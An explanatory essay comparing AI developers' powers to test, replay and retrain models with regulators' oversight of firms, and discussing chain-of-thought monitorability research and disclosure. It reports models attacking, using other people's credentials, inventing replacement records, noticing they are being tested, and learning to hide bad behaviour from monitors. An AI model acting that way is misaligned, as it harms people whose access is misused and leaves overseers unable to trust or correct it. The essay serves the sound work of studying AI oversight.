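An AI developer has powers over a model that no regulator has over a firm. It can copy the model, pause it mid-task, give a thousand copies the same problem, and change one sentence to see whether the decision changes. Järviniemi and colleagues could return Mythos 5 to a close replica of the moment when it attacked. Aircraft investigators cannot rerun a fatal flight with the same crew, and a bank supervisor cannot see what a loan officer would have reported under different capital rules.

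These powers are especially useful for finding rare behaviour. A developer can look for a one-in-10,000 fault by running a model 30,000 times, without harming anyone if the test is safe, whereas a drug company would need 30,000 patients to look for an equally rare side effect. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has new models continue them from the same point. It also uses AI agents that repeatedly change a situation to find what makes a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records.

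When an agent uses a tool in one of OpenAI's replays, another model makes up the tool's response, and an inconsistency may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Even thirty thousand runs will miss a fault that appears only in circumstances the tests never include. Once a company releases a model with a fault, every copy has it, whereas one dishonest loan officer affects only one branch.

Developers can also retrain a model, while a regulator can only change the rewards and penalties that a firm faces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful to a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The result is promising, but nobody has yet shown that this training would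 reverse the decline in the largest models.

If a developer retrains a model by punishing it for writing about bad behaviour in its reasoning, the model may stop writing about the behaviour but continue it. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade its models' reasoning, but it did so by accident while training several released models. It found no clear evidence that this made the models harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Bakker and Anwar's method should reduce the risk of teaching a model to hide bad behaviour, because it does not use a monitor's verdict as the reward.

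Regulators of firms can usually find someone who knows about a problem, such as the Volkswagen employee who talked to Californian officials. If an AI model has a dangerous habit that nobody has noticed, no employee of the developer can report it. A court can order the developer to hand over the model's weights, but even under a court order the developer cannot explain what it does not understand. Fines and prison sentences influence the model only through what the people who run the company do in response.

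Governments can still require developers to find out more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes that developers report an indicator for each. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time. A developer that reported only its best indicator would therefore overstate how well monitoring works.

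Many developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight depends on, and AISI warns that some of these properties could be lost without anyone noticing. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether future models will reason in text at all or only in internal calculations that people cannot read. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary monitoring standards within weeks, according to Inc. Russia.
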